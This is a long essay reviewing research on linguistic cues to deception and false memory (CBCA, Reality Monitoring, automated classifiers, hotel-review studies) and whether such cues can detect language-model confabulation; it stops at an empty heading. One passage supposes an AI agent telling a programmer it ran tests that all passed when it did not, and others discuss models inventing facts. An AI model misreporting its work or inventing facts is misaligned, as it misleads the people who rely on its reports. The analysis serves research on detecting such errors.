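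Individual CBCA criteria are weak cues too. In a 2016 meta-analysis of adults' accounts, Amado and colleagues found an average d of 0.25 across the criteria. Self-deprecation (0.04) and pardoning the perpetrator (−0.02) barely distinguished true accounts from invented ones.

Totals do better than their parts because the errors of different criteria partly cancel out. If each of k criteria separates the groups by d, and any two of them correlate at r, their total separates the groups by roughly:

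d × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

We can test the formula on a study by the psychologist Siegfried Sporer, who asked 72 military trainees to describe an overnight exercise in the Scottish Highlands that only half of them had attended. Seventeen CBCA criteria separated the two groups with an average effect of 0.28, and the average correlation between criteria was 0.13. The formula predicts an effect of 0.65 for the total, and the observed effect was 0.78. If the criteria had all measured the same thing (r = 1), the total would have separated the groups no better than a single criterion.

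### Real cases

Laboratory lies are usually about events that don't matter much to the teller, so evidence from real cases is valuable. But in real cases it is hard to know who told the truth. In several field studies, the experts who scored the statements also decided which ones were true, often using some of the same criteria, so the scores were bound to match the labels. Relying on confessions can cause a similar problem. As Oberlader and colleagues explain, a guilty person has less reason to confess when the victim's statement is poor. True but poor statements are therefore less likely to be confirmed, which makes CBCA look more accurate than it is. Researchers may also mislabel a false memory as either a true account or a lie.

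For these reasons, in *A Meta-Analysis of Field Studies on Criteria-Based Content Analysis*, Sporer, Hauch and colleagues (2025) used strict criteria for how a study had established the truth and included only studies they judged methodologically sound. Some were quasi-experiments, which compare people who have experienced an event with people who haven't. The individual CBCA criteria had much larger effects than most cues in earlier meta-analyses of deception. Effects were similar for allegations of child sexual abuse and for other personal events, but varied with the share of true statements in the sample.

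A study of police cases in central England, published by Akehurst and colleagues in 2011, gives an idea of how demanding such criteria can be. To count as true, a child's statement had to meet at least three of five conditions:

- medical evidence, such as DNA;
- a video of the event;
- corroboration by a witness or by another victim whom the child did not know;
- a guilty verdict;
- a confession before any plea bargain.

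To count as false, a statement had to meet at least three of four conditions, including evidence that the event could not have happened as described or at the stated time. At least one of the first three conditions had to apply, because these don't depend on how good the statement was. Only 31 of 176 cases qualified, 21 as true and 10 as false.

The true statements had higher CBCA totals (g = 0.85), but the confidence interval was wide, from 0.08 to 1.61, because there were so few cases. Using the total alone, the researchers classified 68% of the statements correctly. That figure may be a little high because they did not test their cut-off on new statements.

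An Italian study of children's testimony in court, by Roma and colleagues, found a gap of 2.66. It included only cases in which three experts, who had not seen the testimony, reached the same conclusion as the court. But the court had heard the testimony, so children who testified well may have been more likely to be in the confirmed group. The children in that group were also older (9.2 years on average, against 7.8), which alone could have raised their CBCA scores. The English result is more reliable, despite its small sample.

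### Twenty-five years of automated detection

Software can combine far more features than a human rater can and learn how much weight to give each one. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect human deception automatically from text. They found 289 reports describing 6,136 classifiers, programs that label each text as truthful or deceptive. They combined the results of 3,653 classifiers tested on 97 datasets. The average accuracy was 74.4% (confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%), after adjustment to equal numbers of truthful and deceptive texts.

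The team compared this figure with the averages for other methods. Manual scoring with CBCA or RM reaches about 70%. Interviews that make lying mentally harder, for example by giving the speaker a second task, reach 71%, against 56% for standard interviews. According to another meta-analysis, an effective combination of cues could in theory reach about 68%. Because these figures are similar, Loconte and colleagues infer that the maximum accuracy for detecting deception from words is 70–75%.

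The 74.4% figure averages results from easy and hard tasks, so "ceiling" may be too strong a word for it. Classifiers using data from online experiments were 18.5 percentage points more accurate than those using data from offline experiments, perhaps because online datasets are larger. The comparison with manual scoring is also uneven, because researchers who scored texts by hand often tested their rules on the same statements they had used to set them, which inflates accuracy. Fewer than 1% of the automated classifiers were tested this way.

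More advanced software has made little difference. Methods using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, were only 1.5 points more accurate than those using simple counts of words and other features. Transformer models such as BERT, which researchers usually train further on examples of deception, beat older statistical methods by 3.5 points. Large language models did 1.2 points worse than the older methods, but researchers had mostly asked them for a verdict without training them for the task. The review's literature search ended in March 2025, so it doesn't cover the much stronger models of late 2026.

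Data quality mattered more than the software. Only 36 of the 289 reports, or 12%, used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video. Another 110 relied on participants to lie or tell the truth as instructed, which was associated with accuracy 5.7 points higher than on verifiable statements. In 75 reports, researchers labeled statements true or false based on other evidence, sometimes only people's impressions of who was lying. For the weakest of these labels, the statistical model predicts an accuracy of 13%, far worse than guessing. Loconte and colleagues warn that they could not separate the effect of such labels from other differences between the datasets.

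The most popular dataset, a collection of hotel reviews used in 74 of the 289 reports, has a different flaw. Its genuine reviews came from the travel website TripAdvisor, while paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote the fake ones. A classifier can therefore score well by distinguishing guests from paid workers, without learning anything about deception.

The classifiers also did poorly when one kind of text greatly outnumbered the other. When 90% of the texts belonged to one class, they averaged 83.6% accuracy, while giving every text the more common label would have scored 90%. Real collections of statements are often this lopsided, so accuracy on equal classes can make a detector look more useful than it would be in practice.

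### New topics and new datasets

A cue that marks deception should work on material the classifier has never seen. Researchers tested only 24% of the classifiers in the 2026 review on a separate dataset, and those were 4.7 points less accurate on average. Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy fell to chance when the topic changed, for example when a classifier trained on false opinions was tested on false statements about people's intentions.

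A cue can reverse from one group of speakers to another. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which liars from individualistic cultures used "I" less than truth-tellers did, while liars from collectivistic cultures used it more. Honest people speaking a second language may give shorter, simpler accounts, which a rater could mistake for lies.

Velutharambath's team suspected that much of the field's success came from quirks in how researchers had collected their data. To test this, they built DEFABEL, a set of three collections of short arguments. They chose 30 statements on which people's beliefs differed, such as the claim that eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion. In the first collection, German speakers had to argue for a statement and then report whether they believed it. The argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, whether or not the statement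 was true.

Arguing for a claim can change a person's mind, which would make some of these labels wrong. Participants in the second German collection and an English one therefore reported their beliefs before and after writing. The researchers also raised the stakes and included arguments for true and false versions of each claim.

The usual linguistic cues had at most a negligible correlation with deception in all three DEFABEL collections. A few cues had stronger correlations in other English datasets, but these were still weak, and the cues differed from one dataset to the next. Classifiers that did well on the established datasets performed near chance on DEFABEL. Large language models, including the larger ones, tended to label every text truthful. When prompted to reason step by step, they tended to label texts deceptive instead. Their explanations often cited factual accuracy or a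 personal opinion as a sign of honesty.

This is strong evidence against a universal vocabulary of lying but weaker evidence against CBCA and RM. Both methods are meant for accounts of events, and someone arguing about watermelon seeds has no event to remember. A sceptic could reply that much of the text people want to check isn't based on memories of events either, such as the statement of historical fact that included the invented lighthouse keeper.

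### Lies inside true accounts

About 64% of the reports in the 2026 review studied outright fabrication. Everyday lies are more often part of a mostly true story, like the injury that one of Loconte and Kleinberg's participants added to an account of a real collision.

A rough calculation shows how much this could weaken a cue. Suppose a method separates fully invented accounts from true ones by 0.98, the corrected figure for CBCA and RM, but only a third of each deceptive account is invented, roughly as in Loconte and Kleinberg's experiment. If the rest scores like any true account and the spread of scores stays the same, the difference shrinks to about 0.33 and accuracy falls from 69% to 56%. The loss could be smaller if lying also changes how people tell the true parts. There is some evidence that it does, since liars in the experiments described earlier gave fewer details about those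 parts too. A language model that Loconte and Kleinberg trained to distinguish the rewritten accounts from the true originals was right 64% of the time.

Invented accounts can differ from true ones even when liars borrow from real experience. In the study of driving exams, only 32% of the liars said they had invented the exam freely, yet a total based on seven CBCA criteria was higher by 1.21 for the true accounts. The true accounts were also about 30% longer, averaging 584 words against 451, which gave their narrators more room to meet the criteria. The difference in length was even larger in a German study of children's accounts of traffic accidents, where true accounts averaged 1,003 words and invented ones 435.

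### Compared with unaided judgement

Defenders of these methods can accept most of the criticism and still argue that the alternative is worse. People who judge statements without any method, including professionals who assess credibility, do little better than chance, so even 65% accuracy would be an improvement. Loconte and colleagues argue that software is now the best available option because it matches manual scoring, applies the same rules every time and can handle thousands of statements. They also cite experiments in which accuracy tended to fall when people could intervene in an otherwise accurate program's decisions.

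Direct comparisons between trained and untrained raters give less clear results. In the study of traffic accidents, raters with intensive training correctly judged 67.5% of the true accounts and 77.5% of the invented ones. Untrained raters did equally well on the true accounts but correctly judged only half of the invented ones. In Sporer's study of military trainees, however, a rater with brief CBCA training was right 59.7% of the time, while two untrained raters averaged 58.3%. A discriminant analysis of the trained rater's scores classified 72% of accounts correctly when tested on accounts not used to fit it, so her scores evidently contained useful information that her overall judgements did not reflect.

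She also tended to judge invented accounts to be true. She accepted 92% of the true accounts but caught only 28% of the invented ones, fewer than the 42% that the untrained raters caught. Experienced raters in a Geneva study of abuse allegations showed a similar tendency. Each recognised at least 80% of the confirmed statements, but none recognised more than 55% of the unconfirmed ones. The scoring scheme may partly explain this, because a rater who looks for 19 signs of truth will usually find some of them, even in an invented story.

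## Whether the reasons behind the cues apply to honest errors and to models

Psychologists give two kinds of reason why an invented account should score lower than a true one. The inventor has no rich memory to draw on, and lying imposes burdens such as mental effort, the fear of being checked and the need to look honest. A language model that names the wrong lighthouse keeper never visited the lighthouse and may not be trying to fool anyone, so both reasons are in doubt.

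Meta-analyses offer some evidence that memory matters more in people than the wish to look honest. Vrij and colleagues report average effects of 0.29 in adults and 0.42 in children for CBCA's cognitive criteria, which depend on memory, and 0.13 and 0.19 for its motivational criteria, which depend on the wish to look honest. But the two reasons are hard to separate, because a liar who can't supply a detail and a liar who withholds it produce the same transcript.

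False memories allow a cleaner test because the people who report them aren't lying, so any cue that still works can't depend on the demands of lying. Researchers have mostly left these people out. Short and Bodner point out in *Differentiating accounts of actual, suggested and fabricated childhood events* that researchers usually validate statement analysis methods by comparing true accounts with deliberate fabrications.

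### Witnesses who remember a sign that wasn't there

Schooler, Gerhard and Loftus (1986), in *Qualities of the Unreal*, showed 175 students slides of a road accident. For 90 of them, one slide included a yield sign. The other 85 saw the same junction without the sign and later answered a question that mentioned it in passing. When the researchers then asked everyone directly about the sign, 21 of the misled students said they had seen it and described it, as did 68 of the students who had seen it.

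The two sets of descriptions differed largely as Reality Monitoring predicts. Among students who had seen the sign, 41% mentioned its colour, shape or another sensory property, compared with 19% of the misled students. The witness's own thinking came up in 3% of the real descriptions and 29% of the false ones. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 12% of the real descriptions and 38% of the false ones.

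A reader who called a description false whenever it contained a hedge would be right 63% of the time, given equal numbers of real and false descriptions. That is about as accurate as the total RM score is on lies. But the 63% figure comes from testing the rule on the same data used to create it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a stop sign and 177 high-school students, hedges appeared in about 2% of the real descriptions and 13% of the false ones, so the same rule would have been right only about 55% of the time.

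The misled students used 25 words on average to describe the yield sign, and the others used 18. Lies, by contrast, tend to be shorter than true accounts. The two groups used similar numbers of words for a white building that both had seen, so the misled students weren't simply wordier people. Schooler and colleagues suggest that the misled students noticed how little they could picture and made up for it by explaining themselves.

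The stop-sign experiment also suggested that a false memory can take in a sensory detail from the wording of a question. Among the misled students, 58% of those whose question mentioned the sign's red colour called the sign red in their descriptions, compared with 38% of those whose question mentioned only the junction, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A model's answer can also pick up details from the user's question, and a rater would probably count them in the model's favour.

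Untrained readers classified about 60% of the yield-sign descriptions correctly, a little better than chance. Hints about what to look for helped other readers somewhat. On the stop-sign descriptions, which were not the source of the hints, readers with hints correctly classified 57% of the real memories and 52% of the false ones, compared with 48% and 46% for readers without hints. Each description covered a single familiar object, often in only one sentence, so a rater of whole accounts would have more text to judge from.

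### False memories of whole events

*Criteria-based Content Analysis of True and Suggested Accounts of Events* (Blandón-Gitlin, Pezdek and colleagues, 2009) applied CBCA to longer accounts. Its first experiment used interviews from an earlier study, in which researchers had repeatedly told 45 adults that they had got into trouble at primary school for putting Slime, a toy gel, in a teacher's desk. None of them had done this, but 28 came to have at least some images of it. Two trained raters scored these people's accounts of the prank and of a real event from their schooldays.

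Seven of the 28 had only a partial memory of the prank. Their true accounts averaged 12.5 on CBCA and their false ones 7.9. The other 21 had what the researchers classed as a full memory, and their averages were 13.6 for true accounts and 12.8 for false ones. That gap is about 0.2 standard deviations, which corresponds to an accuracy of 54%.

The second experiment compared true accounts, false memories and lies from the same people. Students carried out 23 short, rather odd tasks, such as sticking pins into a small scarecrow. A week later, an interviewer claimed to have seen videos of them doing two tasks, one they had done and one they hadn't, and asked them to describe both. The interviewer then asked them to pretend they had done a third task. Of the 76 students, 51 developed a full or partial memory of the task they hadn't done, and the table gives the averages for these 51. Raters marked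 each criterion from 0 to 2.

| Average per account | True event | False memory | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 405 | 428 | 363 |
| CBCA total | 11.4 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Logical structure | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Quantity of details | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Superfluous details | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Admitted lack of memory | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

CBCA counts admitted gaps in memory as a sign of truth, and the liars here did report fewer. But people with false memories reported more gaps than people telling the truth, presumably because they had gaps and no reason to hide them. The criterion therefore favors honest but false accounts. The procedure may partly explain the size of the difference, since the interviewer pressed students who couldn't remember a task to try harder.

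False memories were also less coherent than true accounts, while the lies were as coherent as the truth. According to Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, an earlier study by Porter, Yuille and Lehman (1999) also found that accounts of suggested events had as many details as true ones but were less coherent. Honest errors therefore seem to produce different cues from lies, so a rater who had learned the cues to lying would look for some of the wrong things.

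Once again, the outcome depended on how complete the false memory was. For the 32 students with partial memories, true accounts scored about 0.9 standard deviations higher than false ones, close to the average effect for lies. For the 19 with full memories, the difference was not significant. The group averages imply that these 19 students scored about 10.3 for true events and 10.2 for lies, so CBCA did not distinguish their lies from the truth either. Sincere belief therefore may not explain why it failed on their false memories. The lies always came last, after the students had described three other tasks, and this practice may have improved the lies.

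The comparison is also partly circular. In the second experiment, a judge sorted the memories into full and partial by reading the same transcripts that the CBCA raters scored, and a full memory had to include details of doing the task, so accounts in the "full" group were bound to look richer. The students' own ratings partly address this objection, since those with full memories also rated their false memories as clearer, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale against 2.2 for the partial group. CBCA seems to measure how vivid an event is to the person describing it, which usually, but not always, means that the event happened.

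### Children, observers and patients

Repeated suggestion can remove most of the difference between young children's true and false accounts. In *Children report suggested events even when interviewed in a non‐suggestive manner* (Erdmann, Volbert and Böhm, 2004), researchers used suggestive techniques to interview 67 first-graders four times about one real and one fictitious event. Experts who didn't know which event was real then held a fifth, neutral interview. By then, few CBCA criteria differed between the true and false accounts, and the experts had difficulty telling the accounts apart. Several children still believed their false accounts after the researchers had partly explained the deception.

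Honestly mistaken accounts can even contain more detail than true ones. Bruck, Ceci and Hembrooke (2002), in *The nature of children's true and false narratives*, questioned 16 preschool children about four events, two of which had never happened. In one invented event, the child had helped a woman find her lost monkey in a park. By the third of five interviews, most of the children agreed that each event had taken place. Their false stories contained about 13 unprompted details each, compared with 9.5 for a staged event in which a visitor tripped and hurt her ankle.

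The interviewers had supplied the same number of details for the monkey and the ankle, so that can't explain the gap. A monkey hunt may give a small child more to talk about. It also isn't clear how many of the children believed what they said, because interviewers asked those who denied an event to pretend it had happened. The false stories did change more from one interview to the next, but like the varying answers that Farquhar's group looks for in models, this doesn't show in a single passage.

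Shaw (2020), in *Do False Memories Look Real?*, tested whether observers could recognise false memories of serious events. An earlier experiment had led people to falsely remember events such as assaulting someone as a teenager or being attacked by a vicious animal. Observers saw, heard, or both saw and heard one of these people describe a false memory and a true one. In Canada, 57% of 124 students recognised the false memory as false, and in Britain, 44% of 82 did. Neither result differed reliably from chance.

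Shaw then told the observers that one of the two memories was false and asked them to pick it. In Canada 65% chose correctly, but in Britain only 32% did. Across both countries, 106 out of 206 (51%) were correct, which amounts to an AUC of about 0.51. None of the cues the observers reported using was consistently linked to accuracy. The observers had no training, though, and all the recordings came from eight speakers whose true and false memories were of similar length.

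Observers may also attribute a memory to a speaker who doesn't claim to have one. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* reviews experiments in which researchers try to persuade adults that they got lost in a shopping centre as children. In a study by Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, trained coders found at least a partial memory in 35% of accounts of this false event. Only 14% of participants said they remembered it, although 52% believed it had happened.

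The cues still work to some extent when nobody is lying, but how well depends on how full the false memory is. CBCA can do nearly as well on thin false memories as on lies. On full ones, the evidence suggests an accuracy between 50% and 55%.

Köhnken, Manzanero and Scott (2015), in *Statement validity assessment*, take a stricter view. They argue that the CBCA list, which Köhnken helped to write, is suited only to testing whether a witness is deliberately lying. If the witness may have a false memory, they recommend investigating how the statement arose: when the witness first mentioned the event, who was listening, what prompted it and how the account changed afterwards. They say that no method can tell false memories from real ones, which is a slightly stronger claim than the results for partial memories support. Someone checking a model's claim can similarly look at the wording of the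 question, any documents a search tool returned and how widely known the fact is, without judging the style of the answer.

Patients who confabulate might seem a closer match for a model than healthy people with false memories, but we can learn little about them from the experiments above, in which researchers planted memories in volunteers. Kim and colleagues describe clinical confabulation as a pattern in which patients fill gaps in their knowledge with false narratives and remain highly confident. If that is right, patients' accounts should contain few hedges or admitted gaps, unlike those of Schooler's misled witnesses, though this is only an inference from a definition. The definitions also identify confabulation by comparing what patients say with their history and present situation, which requires information beyond the wording.

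### The reasons applied to a model

The table lists the main reasons behind the cues and shows whether each applies to a language model answering a question with no instruction to lie.

| Reason | What it assumes about a person | Does a model meet it? | What it predicts for a model's false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory trace | True accounts draw on perception, false ones on imagination or general knowledge | No. Right and wrong answers both come from patterns in text, though a model learns some facts much better than others | No lack of sensory detail as such; perhaps vaguer wording for facts it learned poorly |
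| Effort | Inventing a story is harder than remembering one | Not while writing. A false name takes no more computation than a true one of the same length | No shortening or simplifying |
| Avoidance of checkable detail | Liars fear that someone will check | Not by itself, but training can reward or punish specific guesses | More or less specific detail, depending on the training |
| Distancing | Lying is uncomfortable, so liars keep themselves out of the story | No sign of it, and most answers have no "I" to leave out | No difference |
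| Admitted gaps | Honest people admit them, and liars hide them | Only in part. A model can learn to express doubt, but not from a wish to seem honest | More admitted gaps near errors, the reverse of the CBCA rule |
| Spontaneous correction | Honest people correct themselves freely, and liars fear looking unsure | Rarely. A model can correct itself partway through, but finished answers tend to read as clean drafts | Few corrections of any kind, with no clear direction |

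Effort is the easiest reason to dismiss. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so producing "Thomas Aldous" takes about as much computation per token as producing "Edwin Marsh". A liar has to keep track of both an invented story and the truth, but a model that has no correct answer has nothing to suppress. However, many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and they may reason for longer about hard questions. The extra computation would show in the length of the reasoning, which a person judging the final passage may never see.

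Checkable detail is a less straightforward cue. Brennen and Magnussen warn that the evidence in people is weaker than it looks, because most of the studies were small and the method's inventors co-wrote many of those with the largest effects. Liars may leave out checkable detail because they fear an investigator will check it. That reason doesn't apply to a model, and developers who score a model only on accuracy reward specific guesses.

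Developers could also train a model with a penalty for each wrong date or name. The model might then learn to leave out details it is likely to get wrong, which is the behaviour the verifiability approach looks for, though without the fear that is supposed to cause it. The direction of this cue may therefore depend on a model's training, so a rule that worked on one version could fail on the next.

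Distancing is a weak cue to deception even in people. According to Vrij and colleagues, a meta-analysis covering at least 22 tests of self-references found no relation to deception. The same was true of negative emotion words.

Admitted gaps also raise a problem of definition. A sentence that begins "I'm not certain, but" signals doubt, so it can't count as model confabulation. A hedge elsewhere in the answer might still be informative. If a model outputs "I don't know when the lighthouse keeper was born" and then gives his name without a hedge, the admission is a reason to check the name. A CBCA rater would instead treat the admission as a sign of credibility.

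Coherence, which isn't in the table, separated honest errors from the truth in the scarecrow experiment, but it's a poor candidate for transfer to models. Kim and colleagues point out that current models write fluently by default, so nearly all their output seems plausible on the surface. Coherence therefore can't separate a model's errors from its accurate statements.

### Answers without a narrator

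A more basic obstacle is that most of what people ask models for, such as a date, an explanation or a summary, isn't an account of a remembered event. At least eight of CBCA's 19 criteria, such as those covering the narrator's feelings and self-deprecation, need an offence or a narrator who was there. An answer about a lighthouse, for example, has no witness to supply the sensory details that RM counts, so mainly times and places remain.

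Two constructed biographies show what that leaves a rater with. Williamina Fleming was a real astronomer, and the facts about her are correct:

> Williamina Fleming was born in Dundee in 1857 and emigrated to Boston in 1878. She joined the Harvard College Observatory in 1881 and found the Horsehead Nebula on a photographic plate in 1888. She died in Boston in 1911.

Honora Tillbrook is an invention, like her observatory and her nebula:

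> Honora Tillbrook was born in Bristol in 1861 and emigrated to Chicago in 1883. She joined the Mount Carrow Observatory in 1890 and found the Lantern Nebula on a photographic plate in 1896. She died in Chicago in 1924.

Each biography has 39 words and names one person, five years, two cities, an observatory and a nebula. Neither contains a sensory detail, a quotation, a hedge, a correction or any sign of the writer's thinking. They get the same score for RM, CBCA and named entities. They also score the same under the verifiability approach if the rater only asks whether a detail could be checked, since someone could in principle search birth and observatory staff records for either woman. Doing that search would quickly distinguish the biographies, but through fact-checking rather than linguistic markers.

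The pair shows that if a model keeps to the usual form of a biography, these scoring methods have no cues for detecting fabrication. It can't show how a model would write about an astronomer who never existed, because the pair is identical in form by design.

Models sometimes write in the first person. If a user asks for a childhood memory of a bicycle puncture, the model can include the hiss of air, a wet dog and a face it claims to have forgotten. Every such story is invented, so a high score on the cues shows only that the model can imitate personal recollection. When a model retells a real witness's account, most of the details come from the witness, so the score mainly reflects the quality of that account.

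The reasons behind the cues apply better to AI agents' reports of their own work. Suppose an agent reports to a programmer that it ran the tests and they all passed. If it did run them, the output is normally in the text it is working from, and it can quote a file name or an odd warning message. If it didn't, it can draw only on what test results generally look like. This is quite close to the difference between episodic memory and a script, so one might expect true reports to contain more unusual detail. But the programmer usually has the log, and reading it is better than judging the agent's style.

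### How wording could still give a model away

A model's true and false statements could still look different, for at least three reasons that don't require the model to have experiences or motives.

Models learn from human writing, and people write differently when they are guessing. They use words like "reportedly" or "probably", or say that little is known about someone's early life. A model that has learned these habits might use such phrases more often on obscure subjects, where it is also more likely to be wrong. Sui and colleagues, who see confabulation as a storytelling impulse, found more story-like language in replies labeled as hallucinations, but people had written the replies in one of their three datasets.

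However, a model asked for a biography has been trained on many biographies, most of them written confidently. The form of its answer therefore depends on the request as well as on the information the model has learned. Post-training also affects the style, and can do so equally for good and bad answers.

The second route is falling back on what is typical. Iffland and colleagues expect liars to leave out details that depart from the usual script, and a model that lacks a fact may also produce whatever is most usual. Before Fleming joined the observatory, she worked as a maid for its director, which doesn't fit the usual script. A model inventing an astronomer would be more likely to give her a degree and a first job.

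Unusual details seem the most promising part of CBCA for models, but the cue can only work where the truth tends to be unusual, and most facts aren't. A birthday in March is no more surprising than one in June, and "Edwin Marsh" is as ordinary a name for a lighthouse keeper as "Thomas Aldous". The cue would also count against true accounts of conventional lives. And a model that gives an unusual true detail about Fleming may still get a date wrong in the next sentence.

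Finally, a model may have some internal signal that its answer is unreliable, and this might affect its wording. Kim and colleagues provide evidence for the first of these claims. They re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. For errors that persisted under every rephrasing, signals from inside the model were more informative than signals from its output. They reason that a confident error contains no verbal cue, so a detector has to use the internal signals. That follows if "cue" means openly expressed doubt, but the text could still differ in subtler ways, such as a slightly more general choice of words.

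A simple calculation shows how much would have to leak from the inside to the outside. Suppose an internal signal separates a model's true statements from its false ones by D standard deviations, and some feature of the wording correlates with that signal at ρ among the true statements and among the false ones. If the wording depends on truth only through the signal, the feature separates the two groups by:

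d = ρ × D

If an internal signal separated true from false statements with a D of 1.5, its AUC would be about 0.86. If that signal had a correlation of 0.2 with wording, the wording would separate them with a D of only 0.3, an AUC of about 0.58. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a model could hold much information about its own reliability while very little of it was detectable in its prose. Sui and colleagues mention research that treats confabulation as this kind of mismatch between what a model outputs and what its internal state represents as true.

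Even if the leak is real, vague wording, typical details and a weak internal signal could all reflect how obscure a subject is rather than whether the statement is true. Models make more errors about obscure subjects, so a cue that detected obscurity would seem to detect confabulation in any test that mixed famous people with forgotten ones. But it would flag a correct biography of a forgotten astronomer and miss a wrong date in a biography of Marie Curie. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare true and false statements about equally obscure subjects, ideally from the same model and in answer to the same kind of question.

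## Tests of human deception cues on machine text

In 2023, two overlapping teams looked for signs of deception in ChatGPT's writing by comparing it with people's. In *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text*, Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson (2023) measured emotion, adjectives, analytic style and readability in 1,200 hotel reviews and 900 news headlines, some written by ChatGPT and some by people. In both sets, ChatGPT's texts were more emotional, more descriptive, more analytic and harder to read. These differences separated machine text from human text with 66% to 86% accuracy, while people typically reach about 50%.

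The team calls ChatGPT's reviews inherently deceptive because a program that has never stayed in a hotel is describing a stay. When the paper came out in the *Journal of Language and Social Psychology*, its new title contrasted "inherently false" AI communication with "intentionally false" human communication. That wording is better, since ChatGPT had only done what the researchers asked. But it still labels the review as a whole, and a review that falsely claims a good night's sleep at a hotel may still be right that the rooms are spacious.

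Later summaries disagree about whether Markowitz and colleagues found AI text more or less descriptive. The correct version is almost certainly "more descriptive", which is what their abstract reports. Ignat, Xu and Mihalcea repeat this in *MAiDE-up* (2024), a study of hotel reviews in several languages. Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023), in *I Slept Like a Baby*, instead call ChatGPT's reviews less descriptive than fake reviews written by people, although earlier in the same paper they say that AI text has more adjectives.

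Reality Monitoring treats rich description as a sign of real experience, but ChatGPT's reviews were not based on any experience. However, adjectives are a crude proxy for sensory detail. For example, "The room was spacious" contains an adjective but would not count as sensory detail under Niveau's rules.

### Thirteen human traits

Giorgi and colleagues compared three groups of 400 reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels. The honest reviews by guests and the fakes by paid writers came from the hotel collection described earlier. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, wrote the third group when asked for positive reviews of 120 words.

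The team used models trained mostly on social media posts to estimate 13 traits of each review's apparent writer, rather than counting deception cues directly. The traits were age, gender, five personality traits, empathy and five unnamed patterns of everyday language. The team reasoned that such traits are related to lying, since younger people, for instance, tend to lie more than older people. They then gave the 13 scores to a classifier. The last column of the table converts the classifier's AUC to an effect size, d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This conversion assumes bell curves of equal width.

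| Groups compared | What differs | AUC | Equivalent d |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and honest human reviews | Machine or human; invented or real stay | 0.966 | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT and fake human reviews | Machine or human | 0.925 | 2.0 |
| Fake and honest human reviews | Invented or real stay | 0.678 | 0.7 |

Every review in the middle row describes an invented stay, so the classifier can't use falsity to tell them apart, yet the AUC is nearly as high as in the first row. The headline figure of 0.966 therefore mostly reflects who wrote the reviews.

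Among the human reviews, the five unnamed patterns alone gave an AUC of 0.670, so the eight named traits added almost nothing. Empathy was the only named trait that differed reliably between honest and fake reviews, though two of the unnamed patterns did too. The empathy measure is also rough, since the model's estimates correlated at only 0.26 with people's own questionnaire answers.

ChatGPT's reviews were closer to the human fakes than to the honest reviews on most traits. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that deceptive text may differ from truthful text whoever writes it. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT and the paid writers had answered the same request, while the hotel guests had written for their own reasons. The shared task could make ChatGPT's reviews resemble the paid writers' even if falsehood affected neither group's writing.

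An appendix to the paper provides further evidence that the traits don't track falsity. The team generated more reviews with other settings and with GPT-4, then compared each set with the honest human reviews using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For empathy, the distance was 0.43 in the main experiment and 0.55 with default settings. With the same new prompt, it was 0.66 for GPT-3.5 and 0.19 for GPT-4.

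All of these reviews were equally invented, so if the empathy score measured falsity, it should not have moved so much closer to the human average when GPT-4 replaced the other model. GPT-4's reviews were also closer to human writing on most other traits. Both models are now obsolete, so the style this classifier learned to recognise is largely of historical interest.

### The missing group

A review can come from a person or a machine, and it can describe a real stay or an invented one. That makes four possible groups, but the hotel studies have only three, because no model has ever stayed in a hotel. The gap causes a problem that no statistical method can solve. Suppose that some score, such as the number of adjectives per 100 words, depends on authorship and falsity as follows:

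score = b + A × machine + F × false + I × machine × false

Here "machine" and "false" are each 1 or 0. F is the effect of falsity in human text, A is the effect of machine authorship in true text, and I is the extra effect of falsity when the writer is a machine. Detecting model confabulation requires knowing F + I, the difference between a model's false statements and its true ones. Honest human reviews average b, human fakes average b + F, and machine fakes average b + A + F + I. These three averages determine F and A + I, but not I by itself.

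For example, suppose that honest reviews average 8 adjectives per 100 words, human fakes 9 and ChatGPT's reviews 12. If machine authorship adds 4 adjectives (A = 4) and falsehood adds 1 fewer in machine text than in human text (I = −1), the model's true and false statements both average 12, and the cue is useless for finding its errors. If machine authorship adds none (A = 0) and falsehood adds 3 more in machine text than in human text (I = 3), the model's true statements average 8 and its false ones 12, and the cue is excellent. The three review averages are the same in both cases.

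*Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text Across Cultures* (Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis, 2025) describes the *MAiDE-up* collection, which contains 10,000 real reviews and 10,000 by a language model, in ten languages, and reports that models trained on it detect the machine's "deception" well. But collecting more reviews doesn't help when a machine wrote every deceptive one and a person wrote every truthful one, as here, so those models may have learned only to recognise machine writing.

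Telling machine text from human text is fairly easy without any information about truth. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 features of style in texts by people and by eight language models, including encyclopedia articles, how-to guides, scientific abstracts, answers to questions and stories. A simple classifier distinguished the human texts from the machine ones with over 90% accuracy in most conditions, but with only 79% accuracy on the open-weight model GPT-oss-120B. The most consistent signals of machine text were a more varied vocabulary and higher entropy, meaning more evenly spread word use. On average, the machine texts were two standard deviations above the human ones in vocabulary variety.

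Deception researchers also use variety of vocabulary as a cue, but they expect liars to use less varied words. A classifier trained on honest human text and false machine text would probably learn instead that varied vocabulary signals falsehood, only because machines wrote the false texts. It would then flag a model's correct answers along with its errors.

Shan and colleagues found that the same features worked much worse on human texts that a model had only edited. A style detector could therefore miss a false claim that a person copied from a chatbot into their own draft.

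### True and false answers from GPT-3

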